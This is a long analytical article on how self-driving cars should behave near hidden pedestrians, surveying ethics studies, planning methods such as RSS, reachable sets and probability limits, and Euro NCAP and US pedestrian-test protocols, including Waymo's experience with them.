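Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, put this question to 1,638 people in two experiments. In the first, 872 participants read about a pedestrian who suddenly appears in front of a self-driving car. The car can stay in its lane and brake, but it may hit the pedestrian. Or it can swerve to the right and brake, but it may hit a bystander on the pavement. The chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80%. Some participants learned that the chance of hitting the bystander was 50%, and others that the car couldn't estimate it.

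Most participants preferred the car to stay in its lane. According to *To Crash or Swerve?*, a Lab Manager article from the Society for Risk Analysis, whose journal published the study, more than 85% chose staying, and about 70% did so when the bystander's risk was unknown. The first figure is only a rough guide, because the article doesn't link it to particular odds, and Meder and colleagues found that preferences varied considerably with the odds.

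When the pedestrian's risk was 20% and the bystander's was 50%, nobody chose to swerve. We can learn little from that, because anyone who simply wanted fewer people hit would have stayed too. When both risks were 50%, neither choice was safer, but participants still found staying more acceptable, so they must have given some weight to staying itself or to something that went with it. They may have been influenced by the bystander being on the pavement and having no part in the traffic. People might judge a swerve into another traffic lane differently, but the experiment didn't include one.

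The second experiment asked 766 people to judge the car after the event. If the car had stayed in its lane, their view of what it should have done didn't depend on whether it hit anyone. If it had swerved, about 40% preferred swerving when it hit nobody, but fewer than 20% did when it hit someone. A manufacturer can therefore expect more blame if its car hits someone while swerving than if it does so during an emergency stop. This is evidence of what people will accept, but it doesn't show which rule injures fewer people.

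The main alternative is to minimise expected harm. For each manoeuvre, the car multiplies the probability of each possible injury by its severity and adds up the results, then picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total. Suppose staying in the lane has an 80% chance of injuring the pedestrian, swerving has a 50% chance of injuring a bystander, and the injuries would be equally severe. Over a hundred such events, a car that always stays would injure about 80 people, compared with about 50 for a car that swerves. Anyone who defends always staying has to justify the 30 additional injuries.

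Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that a rule such as "hitting the brakes" doesn't avoid the problem, because cars distribute risk in ordinary driving too. They asked 1,807 people in Germany to position a self-driving car between two other road users by sliding it sideways in 99 steps. A collision was least likely if the car drove midway between them, and any collision would kill everyone involved. When one of the neighbouring cars carried more people, participants on average moved the self-driving car towards the one with fewer people. They accepted a higher chance of a collision to make the worst collision less likely, and did much the same when they imagined themselves inside the self-driving car.

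This applies even to a car that never crosses a marking. If it moves half a metre away from a stranded motorist on the hard shoulder, it also moves half a metre closer to the lorry on its other side. The result also doesn't contradict the findings of Meder and colleagues, because people may well want a car to weigh harms when it chooses its position in ordinary traffic and still want it to follow a simple rule in an emergency.

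There are also practical reasons for a simple rule. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that braking in a straight line is always the least risky choice in a genuine dilemma, because of how tyres grip and how little the car can know. Lawlor (2022) also concludes that designers should program cars not to swerve off course in such cases.

Davnall's argument is convincing when there may be people on both paths. Braking in a straight line reliably reduces the speed of impact, while swerving uses grip that the brakes need and puts somebody else at risk. The argument doesn't apply when another lane is known to be empty. In the example with the lorry, the car can steer around the person in 50 metres but needs 100 metres to stop.

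Regulation 157 combines the two approaches. It requires a crossing to be at least as safe as braking, which is a comparison of expected harm. It also forbids the car from hitting anyone in its new path, however great the danger in its own lane. In the experiment's 80% case, a car that minimised expected harm would swerve, but one that followed the regulation would stay, because with a 50% chance of hitting the bystander it couldn't count on a clear path.

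### Are these dilemmas realistic?

Another reply is that the comparison misdescribes driving. The comparison comes from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Roff (2018) objects in *The folly of trolleys* that a self-driving car makes a long sequence of choices whose results are never certain, whereas the trolley problem involves a single choice with certain results.

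Roff describes the car's task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty. The car can't observe everything around it, so it works with probabilities for what may be there. After each action, it updates those probabilities using new sensor readings. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each set of probabilities, and engineers judge it by its total reward over time, not by a single decision.

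Roff also has a practical objection, which is that a system that learns from experience would have to go through a dilemma hundreds or thousands of times in training, with someone marking each answer as right or wrong. But the right answer is what the thought experiment was supposed to find. The philosopher Patrick Lin defends such cases because they isolate a question of principle, such as whether the number of lives at stake matters or whether killing is worse than letting die. Roff agrees that they don't have to be realistic for that purpose, but doubts that they help anyone design a car. She would rather examine the objectives that engineers give the system, such as how much risk it may take to save time.

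Her objection to treating outcomes as certain doesn't apply to Meder and colleagues, who gave their participants probabilities or told them that the car had none, but her objection to presenting a single choice does. Their participants decided what the car should do only once the pedestrian was already in front of it, and had no say in how fast it had been going. In the lorry example, the car travelling at 130 km/h had to either hit a person at 45 km/h or cross into another lane, but at 123 km/h it could have stopped within the 90 metres.

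## What should a car do before a hidden child appears?

A car should slow down before it reaches a place where a child could be hiding. How much it should slow down depends on what its designers assume about the child. A bush looks the same to the sensors whether or not a child is hidden behind it, so the driving policy has to choose one speed for both cases. A lower speed reduces the risk of injuring a hidden child but wastes time if nobody is there.

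The rule-based driver that Luo and colleagues use for training examples slows at a gentle 2 m/s² to 4 m/s (14 km/h) before its front bumper reaches the obstruction. In a paired run with no pedestrian, it approaches in exactly the same way and speeds up again only after passing the point where a pedestrian would have crossed its path. Slowing from 50 km/h takes 44 metres, so the car has to recognise the hiding place early. Slowing of this kind helps. In simulations in *OnCue* (2026), a planner that allowed for hidden pedestrians hit far fewer of them than its basic version did.

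A fixed speed of 14 km/h doesn't account for how far the bush is from the road or how likely a child is to be there. Engineers have proposed several ways to calculate the speed instead.

### Assuming a top speed for the child

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formulas for safe distances and proper responses, developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, present it as a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. Its rule for occlusion works like this:

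1. The planner imagines a road user at every position it can't see.
2. It allows each of them any speed up to a limit, which depends on the place and on who has priority there.
3. It drives so that a proper response would still prevent a collision with any of them. A proper response means braking at no less than a set rate once a set response time has passed.
4. At the exposure, it switches to its ordinary rules for visible pedestrians.

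The car has to account for imaginary road users because the gap to a hidden child can become too short for even a perfect response before the child comes into view. Under RSS, a child running faster than the assumed maximum speed is an unreasonable situation, and the car doesn't have to prepare for it.

Take a hedge whose edge is 3 metres from the car's path, and a car with the half-second delay and 8 m/s² braking of the earlier example. The worst-timing formula then gives the highest speed at which the car can still stop:

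| Assumed top speed of the child | Highest speed for the car |
|---|---|
| 5 km/h (the walking test dummy) | 96 km/h |
| 8.6 km/h | 44 km/h |
| 10 km/h (an ordinary run) | 33 km/h |
| 13.6 km/h (a sprint) | 17 km/h |
| 18 km/h | 6 km/h |
| 22 km/h or more | none |

Two of these assumptions come from *High-level Decision Making under Safety Constraints for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, 2024), a dissertation that extends RSS. Wang uses 18 km/h, which 99% of the pedestrians in a German dataset stayed below, and notes that another study put the 85th percentile at 8.6 km/h. Both are defensible assumptions about pedestrian speed, but the car can drive seven times as fast under the lower one.

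Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave most of the numbers open, but they do say that a car may assume a pedestrian behind a parked car will not cut in. In effect, this sets the child's speed towards the road at zero, so the hedge places no limit on the car's speed. If a child does run out, the car must still brake, but it isn't responsible for a collision.

*On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* describes a much stricter RSS criterion, under which the car's average speed from when the pedestrian emerges until the accident must be lower than the pedestrian's. That could keep a car below 10 km/h near hidden areas. So RSS can require a car to slow to a crawl or not to slow at all, depending on the criterion and numbers the designer chooses. The same paper objects that RSS is mainly a way to rule out responsibility, and that its creators don't explain how they assess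 the remaining risk.

Wang's extension also leaves open how a car should approach a hedge that might hide a child. It applies the 18 km/h assumption at pedestrian crossings. Elsewhere, it treats pedestrians as responsible for their own safety as long as the car reacts properly.

### Would such a car crawl past every bush?

One objection is that a car that slowed for the worst case at every bush would be useless. A kilometre of street lined with hedges takes 72 seconds at 50 km/h and 109 seconds at 33 km/h. It takes more than ten minutes at 6 km/h, the speed needed to allow for someone running out at 18 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue more generally that driving would be impossible if drivers had to allow for the extreme worst case.

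One answer is that a car should allow only for what is reasonable to expect of other people. IEEE (2022), an engineers' association that publishes technical standards, gives an example in an overview of its standard 2846. A driver passing a pedestrian could allow for a sudden sideways jump into the road, or could rely on experience and allow for what is reasonably foreseeable. The standard takes the second approach. According to IEEE's *WG*, the web page of the group that wrote the standard, it came out in April 2022 and defines a minimum set of assumptions that safety models must consider.

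A companion guide, IEEE (2024), describes ways to choose values for those assumptions in a given situation, update them as the situation changes, and validate them. In practice this leaves much of the choice to developers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, since they determine both how safe the car is and how well it keeps up with traffic. A good reason to prefer this is that a developer can make its car drive faster by assuming that children move more slowly, while the people who bear the extra risk have no say.

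Human driving provides some evidence for relaxing the worst-case assumptions. Wang checked 12,380 lane changes on German highways against RSS distances, using fairly strict braking assumptions. About 24% broke the rule, and none led to an accident. Wang favours the explanation that drivers use information the basic rule ignores, such as whether the vehicle ahead has any reason to brake. But the sample is too small to show that breaking the rule is safe, because a crash that happened once in 100,000 lane changes would probably not appear in it.

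On a street where children live, it is hard to argue that a child running into the road is not "reasonably foreseeable". But 18 km/h seems too fast to assume for a young child, since the children whom Tomasch and colleagues timed averaged far less.

Slowing to 33 km/h also causes less delay than the objection implies. A car that slows from 50 to 33 km/h for a single ten-metre hedge, using the gentle braking and acceleration of Luo and colleagues' driver, loses a little over a second. If it slows to 14 km/h, it loses about six seconds. The delay becomes serious on streets where one hiding place follows another and the car never gets back up to speed.

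A car that can't leave its lane can also move over within it, but only if the other side is clear. Using the 0.9 metres of spare width on the far side gives the child that much farther to run and raises the highest safe speed from 33 to 52 km/h.

### Keeping a safe stop available

A planner can also use a reachable set, which contains every position a hidden road user could occupy at a given time. For the child at the hedge, the set starts at the hedge's edge and spreads towards the road at the child's assumed top speed. The car may continue only while it has a way to stop that avoids the whole set.

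*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) combines this with planning for the likely case. Every 0.2 seconds, its planner builds a tree of possible speed profiles for the next five seconds and tests each branch twice. The "hope" test checks that the car won't hit anything if visible traffic moves as predicted and nobody emerges. The "prepare" test checks that, at the end of the branch, the car could still stop without entering any position a hidden road user might reach. The planner drops branches that fail either test and follows the remaining one that best combines a smooth ride with the desired speed.

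If no branch remains, the car carries out the emergency stop that the planner verified in the previous cycle. The guarantee relies on this fallback because, as long as the car starts in a safe state and the reachable sets leave nothing out, it begins each cycle with a verified stop available.

Nyberg and colleagues tested the planner in a simulated single lane with a stationary vehicle hidden behind the crest of a hill. The car's target speed was 54 km/h and it could brake at 5 m/s², but its view shrank from 50 metres to 15 as it neared the crest. Stopping from 54 km/h takes about 25 metres, including the 0.2-second delay, so the car must slow to about 41 km/h to be able to stop within 15 metres.

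The first version made no allowance for hidden vehicles, so the car kept its speed and couldn't stop in time. The second added a safety filter that overrode the planner when a collision with a hidden vehicle became possible. It stopped in time, but it braked hard at the crest even when the road beyond was empty, then accelerated rapidly until the filter intervened again. The third version, the full planner, slowed down early, so the filter never had to act, and it also stopped for the hidden vehicle.

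At the hedge, this method gives roughly the same 33 km/h as RSS if both assume a child who runs at 10 km/h. It can allow a higher speed when the car has seen part of the hidden area. Suppose the car sees through a gap in the hedge that the nearest 4 metres of ground behind its edge are empty. A running child is then at least 7 metres from the car's path and needs 2.5 seconds to reach it. A car doing 50 km/h covers almost 35 metres in that time, so if the hedge is less than 30 metres ahead, the whole car can pass it before the child arrives, without slowing. Wang uses the same idea for hidden vehicles, tracking which stretches of road the car has recently seen empty and how quickly a vehicle could have entered them.

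Nyberg and colleagues assume that the car detects everything in its line of sight, and they use traffic rules to limit the reachable sets of hidden road users. Their guarantee therefore covers only road users who obey those rules, which excludes a child who dashes across a highway. Their test had no pedestrians, though the same calculation could include them.

### Limiting the probability of a collision

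RSS and reachable sets don't account for how often children run out, so the car slows as much where a child appears once a century as where one appears once a day. A probability limit does account for this. The designer chooses a tolerance ε, such as one collision in a million passes, and the car drives as fast as it can while keeping the risk below ε.

The hedge shows how much this changes. Suppose children run out at random moments, always at 10 km/h, and the car brakes unless it will get past first. A child takes 0.68 seconds to cross the width of the car. If the car never braked, its front would hit any child whose run began within a particular 0.68-second window, whatever the car's speed. Braking narrows the window. By the time the child is across, it has held the car back by 6.25 metres, or 6.25/v seconds of travel at speed v. The probability of a collision on one pass is therefore

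p = (0.68 − 6.25/v) / (average time between children, in seconds)

with v in metres per second. The formula holds above 36 km/h. Below that the window closes quickly, and it reaches zero at 33 km/h. At 50 km/h, with one child a day, p is about one in 380,000. A tolerance of one in a million gives these speeds:

| How often a child runs out | Highest speed for the car |
|---|---|
| Once an hour | 33 km/h |
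| Once a day | 38 km/h |
| Every two days | 44 km/h |
| Every four days | 68 km/h |
| Once a week | above any speed limit |

The method slows the car to 38 km/h if one child a day runs out from behind the hedge, but doesn't slow it at all if only one a week does. Few people could say which rate is right for a particular hedge. The method is much less sensitive to unusually fast runners, though. Under RSS, a designer who allows for a child running at 18 km/h has to slow the car to 6 km/h. Under this method, if one child a day ran out and only one in a hundred ran that fast, the fast runners would account for about 3% of the permitted risk at 38 km/h.

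A limit of one in a million still allows a car to hit a child about every three years if a thousand cars pass the hedge each day. The limit also treats all collisions alike. A car travelling at 38 km/h hits a child who appears at the worst moment at about 14 km/h. At 68 km/h, the impact speed is about 48 km/h, at which an adult's risk of death is close to 10%. A better limit would weight each collision by the injury it is likely to cause.

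Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, built a controller on this principle. They simulated the car's approach many times from different positions and speeds, with pedestrians emerging at random, and recorded the share of runs that ended safely in a table the car can look up as it drives. While the probability of safety is above the target, 1 − ε, the car drives normally. When it drops below, the controller chooses the acceleration closest to normal that raises it again, and a larger shortfall requires a faster rise. In their tests, a car at 93% with a target of 95% had to gain at least 0.4 percentage points a second.

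The test, in the driving simulator CARLA, had pedestrians walking out from behind a parked truck at 1 m/s. The first appeared after a few seconds, and others followed about six seconds apart on average. The car had to stay in its lane. Wang and colleagues ran 50 trials for each controller and starting position. These are the results for a car that started 120 metres away at 22 km/h:

| Controller | Trials without a collision | Travel time |
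|---|---|---|
| Probability limit, ε = 5% | 98% | 23.5 s |
| Brakes whenever there is any risk | 98% | 31.4 s |
| Always stops, then continues | 96% | 28.8 s |
| Plans for the worst-case pedestrian | 90% | 29.2 s |
| TransFuser, a learned driving system | 70% | 19.1 s |
| Holds a set speed | 74% | 9.3 s |

The probability limit was as safe as constant braking and a quarter faster. The worst-case planner should in theory have had no collisions, but its model of how the car moves was slightly wrong, which is a weakness of any method with a guarantee.

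A tolerance of 5% is very high for real traffic, and 50 trials can't show that the risk is much lower. A controller with a true collision risk of 5% would complete 50 trials without a collision about 8% of the time. Confirming a risk of one in a million would require millions of trials and a pedestrian model accurate enough to make the results meaningful.

### Estimating whether anyone is there

The remaining approach keeps a running estimate of whether a person is behind the obstruction and what that person might do. Engineers call this estimate, a set of probabilities, a belief. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) uses active inference, a neuroscience theory in which an agent chooses actions that lead to the observations it prefers and reduce its uncertainty. For the car, the preferred observations are steady progress and no collision, and it can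 reduce uncertainty by moving to where it sees more.

The program keeps 100 guesses about the hidden area. Each guess includes whether a pedestrian is there and, if so, where they are and how fast they are moving. At every step, the program moves the guesses forward in time, compares them with the sensor readings, and gives more weight to those that fit. It then tests 100 possible sequences of steering and braking against the guesses, refines the best ones, and carries out the first action of the resulting sequence.

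With ordinary updating, the program discards any guess in which the child would have walked into view by now, although the child may be standing still behind the bus. After a few seconds, it puts the probability of a hidden child at zero. Chen and colleagues fix this by moving such a guess back to its starting position for as long as the car can't see that position. In a run without the fix, the estimate fell to zero, and the car accelerated and hit the pedestrian. With the fix, the car slowed down and passed safely.

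The planner also considers unlikely behaviour. For planning only, a fraction of the imagined pedestrians suddenly surge forward, freeze or reverse. When that fraction rose from zero to 80%, the collision rate fell from 9.5% to 2.3%.

Each simulated run started with the car 25 metres from the near end of a ten-metre obstruction, at 36 km/h. There were five kinds of pedestrian, with 600 runs in all for each setting. The table gives the collision rates when the program started out certain that nobody was there (a belief of 0) and when it started with an 80% probability that somebody was:

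| Pedestrian | Car's distance when the pedestrian sets off | Collisions, belief 0 | Collisions, belief 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitates: walks, stops, backs up a little | 15–25 m | 39.2% | 3.3% |
| Starts slowly, then sprints when the car is 4–8 m away | 15–25 m | 83.3% | 15.0% |
| Turns back when the car is 4–8 m away | 15–25 m | 56.7% | 7.5% |
| Stops dead in the road | 15–20 m | 95.8% | 0.8% |
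| Rushes out at high speed | 10–15 m | 100% | 0% |
| All five | | 75.0% | 5.3% |

A pedestrian who rushes out late is the clearest case of sudden entry, and the car avoided all of those collisions when it expected someone to appear. The cautious car had the most trouble with pedestrians who changed their movement after coming into view. Slowing down beforehand gives the car time to respond, but doesn't help it predict what the person will do next.

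Three other programs did worse. One that reacted only to visible pedestrians collided in 82.2% of runs. Another that always slowed to a fixed low speed near the obstruction collided in 41.3% of runs overall and in 86.7% of those where somebody rushed out. The third, trained by trial and error, collided in 27.5% of runs. It had learned to drive quickly around the danger on much the same path every time.

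These figures come from a car that could steer, so they would probably be worse for one confined to its lane. The pedestrians were also very fast, with top speeds of 14 to 29 km/h. More importantly, every test run put a pedestrian on the road, so a high starting estimate of that chance was always close to the truth. On a real street, a car that assumed an 80% chance of a pedestrian at every bush would be wrong at nearly all of them. In the test, that car's successful runs took about 2.2 seconds longer than those of the car that expected nobody, and it would repeat this delay at every bush.

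### Schools, parked cars and visible children

A car therefore needs a basis for being more cautious at one bush than at another. Chen and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and text together, could set the starting estimate from the scene. For example, it would set a high estimate for a bus stopped at a pedestrian crossing. They describe this as a route to deployment but did not test it.

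The other methods can use the same cues. Near a school at drop-off time, a designer can raise the child's assumed speed in RSS, or raise how often a child is assumed to emerge in the probability limit. Raising that rate from once a week to once an hour slows the car at the hedge to 33 km/h. The limits in RSS can already vary with position on the map and with who has priority. In a residential street, pedestrians have priority and the car has to be wary of them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider it common sense not to worry that someone on the pavement beside a fast road will suddenly run out.

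Parked cars matter mainly because they are close to the self-driving car's path. A child who runs out from between two of them may be only a metre from that path, so no speed guarantees that the car can stop in time. Slowing down still makes the impact lighter, and moving away from the parked cars within the lane gives the car more time.

A visible child is someone to avoid and also a sign that another child may be hidden nearby, because children often play together. Suppose one hedge in a hundred hides a child, and drivers see another child nearby ten times as often when a hedge hides one as when it doesn't. Seeing a child then raises the probability of a hidden one from 1% to about 9%. But in Chen and colleagues' tests, even with a starting estimate of 20%, the car still collided in 29.3% of runs. Accurate probabilities may not make a car careful enough unless it also gives great weight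 to the harm of a collision.

The Waymo car in Santa Monica had all of these cues at once, but a car passing bushes beside a highway may have none. If a child runs out from the bushes once in ten years, a car passing at 100 km/h has about a one in 700 million chance of hitting that child. This is far below any tolerance used here, so a probability limit lets the car keep its speed. RSS, assuming a child running at 10 km/h, would require the car to slow to 33 km/h if the bushes were 3 metres from its path. If the child appears at the worst moment, the car that kept its speed hits the child at about 82 km/h, a speed that would kill most adults.

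## How are these situations set up on test tracks and in simulators?

On a test track, a moving platform carries a dummy out from behind parked vehicles as a car approaches. In a simulator, a script moves a virtual pedestrian the same way. The European child test mentioned earlier comes from Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety star ratings. The test measures emergency braking well, but the tester sets the car's speed in advance, so the result can't show whether the car would have slowed down for the parked vehicles.

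### A child test from start to finish

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) contains the version now in force. The laboratory parks a small family car and, behind it, a small SUV beside the test car's path. Both are dark, and the child dummy crosses in front of the family car. Its companion, Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), gives the distances. The test car passes one metre from the parked vehicles, and the dummy crosses one metre ahead of the family car. The dummy starts four metres from the middle of the test car's path and reaches full speed within the first metre. Euro NCAP calls it a running child, although it moves at only 5 km/h.

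A run goes like this:

1. Robots steer the car in a straight line and hold its speed at 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 km/h.
2. The laboratory times the dummy so that a car that did nothing would hit it with a chosen part of its front. This aim point is a quarter, half or three quarters of the way across the car, counted from the child's side.
3. The run is valid only if the car stays within 1 km/h of the chosen speed and 5 centimetres of the chosen path until one of its safety systems intervenes.
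4. When the car has lost 5 km/h, the accelerator robot lets go. Nobody touches the brake pedal.
5. The run ends when the car stops, hits the dummy, or no longer has the dummy in its path.

The track must be dry, with a friction coefficient of at least 0.9. The protocol includes the same combinations by day and by night, for a total of 36.

The aim point affects the difficulty a great deal, because it determines how long the child is in view. Suppose the car is 1.9 metres wide, has its sensor in the middle of its front, and responds as in the worked example, with a half-second delay and braking at 8 m/s². The dummy comes into view when it is about two metres from the middle of the car's path:

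| Aim point | Reaction window at 60 km/h | Impact speed from 60 km/h | Highest speed that allows a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way across | 1.1 s | 37 km/h | 39 km/h |
| Halfway | 1.5 s | 16 km/h | 56 km/h |
| Three quarters of the way across | 1.8 s | none | 74 km/h |

By this calculation, a car that does nothing until it sees the dummy can still stop in time in 14 of the 18 daytime combinations, so a car can do well in the test without foresight. The test is harder for cars that respond more slowly, like the ten that Taylor measured, and it separates good emergency braking from bad.

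### How Euro NCAP scores the test

The manufacturer first predicts how the car will do in each combination. The laboratory then checks a random sample, three from a standard range and two from an extended range, by day and again by night. Each result gets a colour according to the impact speed. When a car starts at 60 km/h, the bands are:

| Impact speed | Colour | Share of the points in the standard range |
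|---|---|---|
| No impact | Green | 100% |
| Up to 10 km/h | Yellow | 75% |
| Over 10, up to 20 km/h | Orange | 50% |
| Over 20, up to 30 km/h | Brown | 25% |
| Over 30 km/h | Red | 0% |

The car in the example, which hits the dummy at 16 km/h, would get half the points for that combination. In the extended range, any colour except red counts in full. If a car does worse than predicted, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and the car has to pass both.

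The test is close to a lane-confined one, because the robot keeps the car straight until the system intervenes. In the extended range, Euro NCAP also accepts steering around the dummy, but only within the lane. The system must determine how much free space the lane has, and brake or issue a warning if there isn't enough.

All of this is worth 2.5 points. Frontal collisions carry 60 of the 100 points for crash avoidance, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, so a manufacturer loses few points if its car does badly in the hidden-child test.

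### What the 2026 variations add

The previous version, Euro NCAP's *Test Protocol* (2023), used only the halfway aim point. A manufacturer could therefore tune its system to one child at one walking speed. The 2026 protocol adds the other two aim points and a set of small changes called robustness layers. For the hidden child, they include these:

- The dummy moves 3 km/h faster or 2 km/h slower.
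- It starts three metres from the middle of the car's path instead of four.
- It crosses at an angle of 20 degrees to its usual path.
- A human driver takes over from the robots four seconds before the expected impact.
- The child walks out through a 1.3-metre gap between the two parked vehicles.
- The vehicles swap places, so that the taller SUV is next to the child.

The faster dummy makes the biggest difference. At 8 km/h and with the halfway aim point, the highest speed from which the car in the example can stop falls from 56 to 29 km/h. Euro NCAP allows for this by accepting any result except red. Starting the dummy closer hardly changes the reaction window, because the dummy still comes into view at the same place, but it removes 0.7 seconds in which a car might have noticed the dummy moving behind the parked vehicles.

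The laboratory tests only one of the first four changes, picked at random. It tests the new parking layouts only if Euro NCAP asks; otherwise, the manufacturer supplies data from real roads. The hidden-child test has ten applicable layers that share a quarter of a point. Each is therefore worth 0.025 points, a weak incentive to build a system that copes with all of them.

Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues describe the crash research behind the variations in *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*. They examined 1,017 German crashes in which a pedestrian crossed straight in front of a car, and something had blocked the view in 41% of them. The speed limit was 40 or 50 km/h in 76% of the crashes and 60 km/h or more in only 1%. A test with speeds up to 60 km/h therefore covers most of these crashes but leaves out the rare ones on fast roads.

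### Other tests with pedestrians

FMVSS 127, the American emergency-braking rule for all new light vehicles, also includes a test with a hidden pedestrian. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) corrected an error in that test. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) gives the rule's upper speeds as 45 mph (72 km/h) for pedestrians and 90 mph (145 km/h) for vehicles ahead.

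Manufacturers have to comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate by 1 September 2029. In late November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the date to 1 September 2031. The change is still a draft, although NHTSA's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes it sound final. The public will have 60 days to comment, according to 林 (2026) in *美擬延後自動緊急煞車強制令兩年 放寬車廠至2031年合規*, and small manufacturers would get until September 2032 instead of September 2030.

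In one of UN Regulation 157's track tests, a pedestrian dummy crosses the lane in plain view at 5 km/h. In another, a dummy is stationary in the lane, and the car has to stop for it from speeds up to the system's maximum.

| Test | Pedestrian | Hidden at first? | Car's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP, child | Crosses at 5 km/h | Yes | 10–60 km/h |
| Euro NCAP, adult | Crosses at 5 or 8 km/h | No | 10–60 km/h |
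| Euro NCAP, adult | Walks along the lane at 5 km/h | No | 10–80 km/h |
| FMVSS 127 | Several situations | In one of them | Up to 72 km/h |
| UN Regulation 157 | Crosses at 5 km/h | No | Up to 60 km/h, or faster if the authority wants |
| UN Regulation 157 | Stands in the lane | No | Up to the system's maximum, at most 130 km/h |

None of these tests puts a hidden pedestrian in front of a car at highway speed, and neither does the *Test Protocol for Basic Driving Assistance* from ASEAN NCAP, the South-East Asian counterpart of Euro NCAP. It includes a crossing pedestrian, but the road user that comes from behind an obstruction is a motorcycle, and the obstacle in its 110 km/h test is a stationary car. One useful feature is that the driver-assistance system controls the speed during the run, up to a set limit, without anyone using the pedals.

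The speeds are low partly because of the equipment. Euro NCAP excuses its laboratories from some of the fastest runs involving other vehicles because of the target platforms' limits and the risk of damage. Simulator runs carry no risk of physical damage.

### How a simulator releases the pedestrian

The CARLA simulator has a public ranking of driving software, and its *Traffic Scenarios* lists the situations used in that ranking. In one, a pedestrian walks into the lane from behind a parked vehicle. The car may steer around the pedestrian unless the tester blocks the next lane. WISE Lab's *EURO NCAP Crash Avoidance Scenarios* lets testers run the European track tests in simulation, including the one with the hidden child.

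Scripts usually start the pedestrian with a trigger, a condition that the simulator checks at every time step, because most cars would arrive too early or too late if the pedestrian left at a fixed time. A distance trigger releases the pedestrian when the car comes within a set distance of the crossing point. A time trigger does so when the car, at its current speed, is within a set number of seconds of that point.

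Both make the test depend on how the car drives. Suppose a distance trigger releases a child when the car is 40 metres away. The child runs at 10 km/h and starts 8 metres from the middle of the car's path, which is right for a car doing 50 km/h. If the car doesn't respond to the child at all, this is what happens at other speeds:

| Car's speed | Time to the crossing point | Where the child is when the car arrives |
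|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.8 s | More than 4 m past the car's path |
| 40 km/h | 3.6 s | 1 m past the car's path |
| 50 km/h | 2.9 s | In front of the middle of the car |
| 60 km/h | 2.4 s | 0.4 m short of the car's path |

Only a car travelling at about 45 to 57 km/h would hit the child. A car that has slowed to 40 km/h misses the child without having to react, and so does one speeding at 60 km/h. Neither result is evidence of safety, because a child who set off 0.7 seconds later would be directly in front of the slower car.

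A time trigger solves this problem for cars at a steady speed. If it is set to 2.9 seconds, the child ends up in front of the middle of the car whether the car is doing 30 km/h or 60. But it doesn't work for a car that is still slowing down. Suppose the trigger fires when the car is 29 metres from the crossing point, doing 36 km/h and braking gently to 14 km/h because of the parked vehicles. The car is still about seven metres away when the child has finished crossing its path. If the car stops to wait before the trigger fires, its time to arrival becomes infinite, and a script with no backup condition never releases the child.

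The careful car may well deserve to pass, but it faced an easier test than the careless car did. A tester therefore can't compare the two results or tell how well the careful car would have braked in the harder test. Testers can instead release the child at many different moments, regardless of what the car does, and count the collisions. This is closer to real life, where children don't time their entry to suit the car, but it wastes most of the test runs. Testers can also control the exposure directly, as some newer test-generating programs do.

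### What happened when Waymo took the child test

Euro NCAP's robots avoid the trigger problem by holding the speed constant. A self-driving car chooses its own speed, which affects the test, as Waymo found in 2021. *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, by Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues, describes how the company put one of its cars through an earlier version of the hidden-child test.

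The car detected the dummy while it was still waiting to the right of the parked vehicles, and slowed down. The present layout may have the same weakness. If the parked car is 1.8 metres wide, the dummy starts about 25 centimetres beyond that car's far side, where an approaching car with long-range sensors could detect it from far back on a straight road.

The Waymo car also slowed for the parked vehicles themselves, and for a junction farther along the track. As a result, it was below the required test speed when the dummy came out. To get the intended emergency, the testers:

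- added two more vehicles to hide the dummy, and put objects under the vehicles because the sensors could see beneath them;
- deleted the side road and its stop sign from the car's digital map;
- covered every sign on the track.

After these changes, the car avoided the dummy at all five speeds tested, from 10 to 60 km/h. The testers also changed a test in which the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped one. The Waymo car saw the stopped vehicle over the roof of the one in front and slowed early, so they used a taller lead vehicle.

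Schnelle and colleagues all worked for Waymo, which had an interest in showing that tests for ordinary cars are too easy for its self-driving cars. They give no figures for how much the car slowed before the dummy appeared. They say that the car was sometimes unsure whether the vehicles beside it were parked or standing in a traffic lane, and they call some of the slowing spurious, so not all of it came from anticipating children. A car that slows because it has misread the scene may not slow on a street where the markings are clear.

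Even so, their account shows why a test designed for emergency braking can miss anticipation. A car that anticipates well prevents the emergency that the test needs, so the testers removed the cues that made the car cautious and measured only its reactions. They had good reason to do this, since a car also needs to brake well when it gets no warning. In the cyclist version of the test, the car slowed so early in the unmodified runs that the potential for serious injury was lower, and adding obstructions raised that potential again.

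The score would not have shown the difference anyway. Two cars with the braking of the worked example might pass parked vehicles on a street with a 50 km/h limit, one keeping to 50 km/h and the other slowing to 30. With the 5 km/h dummy and the halfway aim point, both stop in time and get green. If a real child runs out at 10 km/h with the same aim point, the first car hits the child at 41 km/h and the second at 18 km/h.

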